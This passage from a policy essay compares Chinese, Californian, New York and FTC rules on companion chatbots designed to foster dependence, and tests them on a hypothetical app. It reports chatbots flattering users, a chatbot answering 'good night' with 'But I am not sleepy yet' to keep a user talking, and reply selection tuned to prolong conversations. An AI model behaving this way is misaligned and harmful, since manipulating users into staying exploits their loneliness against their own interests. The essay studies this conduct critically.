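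VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they fought its retirement. The protests fit that explanation but don't prove it. People also protest when a company discontinues a tool they find useful, and Mint quotes a subscriber who complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was patronizing. The protesters also wanted back a different version from HH, which had disappeared months before the first protests.

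Software developers kept access for longer through OpenAI's programming interface. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the chattier version that many fans preferred, and the remaining versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, so that people could run it themselves without the company maintaining it. This would protect users from the sudden loss that Replika's users suffered, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model's sycophancy or withdraw it from someone it was harming.

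## Laws on chatbots designed for dependence

Lawmakers in China and several US states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. Some rules concern what companies design the chatbots to achieve. Others require or forbid particular features, make companies disclose that the chatbot is a machine, or specify what companies must do when a user is in danger.

| What the rule regulates | China | California | New York |
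|---|---|---|---|
| Design goal | Dependence may not be a goal of the service | None | None |
| Feature | Reminder after two hours, no obstruction of exit | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | None |
| Disclosure | Tell every user that the service is AI | Tell users who might take it for a person, and all known minors | Remind users that it is a computer |
| Crisis | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact | Publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help |

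### China's rules on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued China's Interim Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public sustained emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction.

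The final definition adds the word "sustained", which was not in the December 2025 draft, so its scope is narrower. But the final text doesn't specify how long or how emotional the interaction has to be. This is a problem for general assistants, since a person may start by asking one for help with a report and later confide in it every night. Lawyers writing for Mondaq suggest looking for a stable persona, a relationship that continues across conversations, emotional support, and a business that uses the bond to lengthen use or increase spending. Regulators may apply other criteria.

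Article 10 of the final text bars providers from making it a goal of their services to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. The ban protects adults as well as children.

Article 8 also forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. English-language accounts differ on whether a violation requires all three. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the last two with "and", while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* uses "or". If "and" is right, a user who keeps failing to cut down but still sees friends might not be covered. Regulators would also have to prove damage to relationships, and the research on that so far offers mostly correlations and users' own accounts.

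The final text also requires providers to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 18 doesn't limit the reminders to users who show signs of dependence, although Latham & Watkins' summary does. The reminder doesn't interrupt the conversation, so it is milder than XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout. The article also doesn't define "continuous", so a person who chats for 90 minutes, eats dinner and chats for another 90 may never see a reminder.

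If the provider detects signs of excessive dependence, it must show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. This may not help much, because many Replika users grew attached even though they knew their companion was artificial.

Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and bars it from continuing the conversation to hold the user back. A character that seizes the user's arm and refuses to let go would clearly break this rule. XiaoIce's reply to "good night", "But I am not sleepy yet", is a harder case, because a regulator would first have to decide whether "good night" counts as a request to leave.

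The rules are strictest for minors. Providers must not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.

### Assessments and penalties

Providers must send regulators a safety assessment before launching a human-like service or adding related features, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment before listing the app. The assessment includes the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Dependence isn't a separate category, as Just Security points out, so regulators will receive engagement figures but no direct measure of it.

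The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) where no other law sets a penalty. The maximum is 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. A company with the $100 million in annual revenue that Chai reports would earn 200,000 yuan in less than three hours. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat.

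### How Chinese companies responded

The largest companies removed their user-made characters. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao did so on 30 June. On 4 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would remove theirs on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Just Security reports that Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had 166 million, though these totals include people who used the assistants for other things.

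The Measures did not require the companies to withdraw companions for adults. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily (2026) that high compliance costs and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction made it safer to suspend the features. The companies may also have had a commercial motive. 聯合新聞網's *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架* cites another Chinese outlet's analysis, which found that casual chats with niche characters used a lot of computing power and brought in little money.

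ByteDance kept Maoxiang, its separate app for chatting with characters, and directed Doubao's users to it. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. The app's mode for minors offered just four characters, all of them teachers or homework helpers, but a child could avoid it by registering with an adult's details. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The closures don't show that fewer people became dependent, because users could move to another app.

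The closures caused people who were already attached the kind of loss that Replika's users had mourned. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. Doubao let people view and save their histories until 15 October, but Qwen announced that access would end with the service, according to 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026). The Measures require advance notice of a closure where possible, and users received eleven days' notice.

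Paying users also complained. On 15 July, The Beijing News (2026) found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer website. In one, a self-described minor said the app kept forcing changes to the persona of a companion they had paid to unlock. The complaint about lost money may be fair, but the rules forbid flirtatious companions for minors.

### What California removed from its bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and give a reminder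 every three hours to take a break.

According to Plural Policy (2025), operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the remedies in an earlier version of the bill as an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The bill originally included a rule on engagement itself. According to a California Legislature analysis, the rule required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from providing "rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of ..." or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

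Another analysis of the bill calls the first part a ban on variable reinforcement schedules. Slot machines use such a schedule. Players know that some pull will pay out but not which one, so they have a reason to pull again. A companion that occasionally and unpredictably sends an affectionate selfie could work the same way. The rule might also have affected swiping for alternative replies, although it isn't clear that a better reply counts as a reward.

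Legislators had removed the clause by the version of 4 September 2025. They also dropped regular audits by independent third parties and limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) still describes the bill as an attempt to address "emotional manipulation risks", but its list of duties now begins with disclosure.

A coalition led by the industry group TechNet had opposed the bill. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, also saw possible constitutional problems. Legislators may have made the cuts for either reason, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

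Padilla's follow-up bill, SB 300, would change what an operator has to know before the law's duties apply. It passed the state Senate 38–0 and was pending before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

### New York and two states that go further for minors

New York's law, S3008C, defines AI companions much as California's does. According to Just Security, it includes duties to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. Such a reminder might have helped the man who asked XiaoIce whether it was human, though he wouldn't have learned from it why the chatbot kept inviting him to stay.

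Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027 and deal more directly with manipulation. For minors, they address reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as though the user were abandoning it. These protections don't cover adults, even though most participants in the research on manipulative farewells and emotional dependence were adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

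In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to conduct studies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. According to Mondaq, its questions covered how companies approved characters, tested for safety, enforced age limits, used conversation data and designed their products commercially. The questions about commercial design are the most closely related to how companies earn money from engagement.

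The answers could include training records and A/B test results that outside auditors never see. But nearly a year after the orders, Just Security reported that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

### Testing the rules on one product

Suppose a company sells an app called Harbor to adults. For every message, Harbor drafts four replies and sends the one that a reward model rates most likely to get an answer, as Chai's app did. The company has also added a filter for goodbyes, so anyone who says good night gets a plain "Good night" in return. Harbor identifies itself as AI and refers suicidal users to a helpline.

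The filter fixes the most visible problem, but only when the user says goodbye. Before then, the reward model may have influenced dozens of replies. A tired user who hasn't yet said goodbye late at night may get a reply that opens a new subject instead of one that lets the conversation wind down.

| Rule | Likely result for Harbor |
|---|---|
| China: no obstruction of exit | Passes |
| China: reminder every two hours | Must add the reminder, but can keep its reward model |
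| China: no dependence as a goal | Uncertain |
| China: consent for training on sensitive conversations | May need users' separate consent |
| California's law as enacted | Passes |
| California's removed clause | Probably fails |
| New York's law | Passes |
| FTC information order | Would have to answer questions about its design, if it received one |

Under Article 10 of the Chinese rules, the outcome depends on how regulators describe Harbor's goal. Its makers would say that they want enjoyable conversations and that a user's reply is a sign of enjoyment. Rewarding continued conversation shows that they want people to keep talking, but not that they want them to become dependent. The case against them would be stronger if they had kept the reward unchanged after their own data showed users repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app.

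The consent rule in Article 16 could matter more in practice. A provider may not train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent, unless another law or regulation allows it. Harbor's reward model learns from what people wrote just before they stayed or left, and conversations with a companion often touch on health or sex. But because the rule is meant to protect privacy, Harbor could keep the same reward if enough users agreed or the company removed the sensitive details.

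California's removed clause would have applied most directly, because "response rates" nearly describes what Harbor's reward model predicts. The clause would have required reasonable steps against increased engagement, and the company built a system to increase it, so it would be hard for the company to defend itself by arguing that none of its replies explicitly encourages anyone to stay. The clause was also so broad that, taken literally, it could cover a chatbot that gained users because its jokes were funnier or its memory more accurate.

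### Free expression

In the United States, industry groups warned that SB 243 would violate the First Amendment. The objection is serious because a rule against clingy messages restricts what a chatbot may say. A rule about rewards might be easier to defend because it wouldn't forbid any particular sentence. Harbor could still send any of its four drafts, as long as it didn't choose among them by predicting which would keep the user talking. The company could reply that choosing what to send is also expression. The ruling in the Character.AI case separated design from expression, but the case settled before the question was finally resolved.

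The concern is greater in China, where Article 8 prohibits inducing dependence but also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism". An obligation to monitor intimate conversations for signs of distress can also make it easier to monitor them for political opinions. Another country could adopt the rule on exits without these prohibitions.

### Adult choice

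Adults may reasonably want an AI companion even if they become attached to it. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old quoted by Fu, turned to AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age. She suspects, as many Chinese people do, that the government wants women to have children instead of AI boyfriends. The Measures don't state this aim, but they let officials decide which relationships are excessive.

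The people who wrote China's rule bear some of the responsibility for the companies closing their companions, because cautious companies often withdraw a product when a rule is vague and the authorities can shut the product down. Supporters of the rule have a point that the companies chose to do this and that adults in China may still use companions.

A better reply is that people need information to make a choice. Harbor selects replies to keep the conversation going, but users can't tell this from the replies themselves. A company could disclose it in one sentence and let adults decide for themselves. None of the companion laws compared here explicitly requires that disclosure, although Latham & Watkins mentions transparency duties in China's older rules on recommendation algorithms. Disclosure wouldn't be enough for someone who already finds it hard to stop.

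### Proving intent

A company is unlikely to write down that it wants users to become dependent. Just Security acknowledges that what comforts one person may be dependency for another, and expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart. But engineers have to specify what a reward model predicts, and managers record which A/B test results they prefer. Chai made its screen-time goal public. Such records can prove that a company sought more use, which would be enough under a rule like the clause California removed, but not under a rule that bans companies from making dependence a goal.

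It may also be unclear whose intent counts. If a user creates a jealous girlfriend character, a platform recommends her and another company supplies the language model, each can blame the others for her clinginess. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticize the Measures for not making clear whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk assessment before a service launches.

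An assessment could avoid much of the dispute over intent by measuring effects. A provider could ask random samples of users whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and compare the answers before and after it changed the reward. Article 23 of the Measures already lets regulators add other important subjects to the safety assessment, so China could require this without rewriting its rules.
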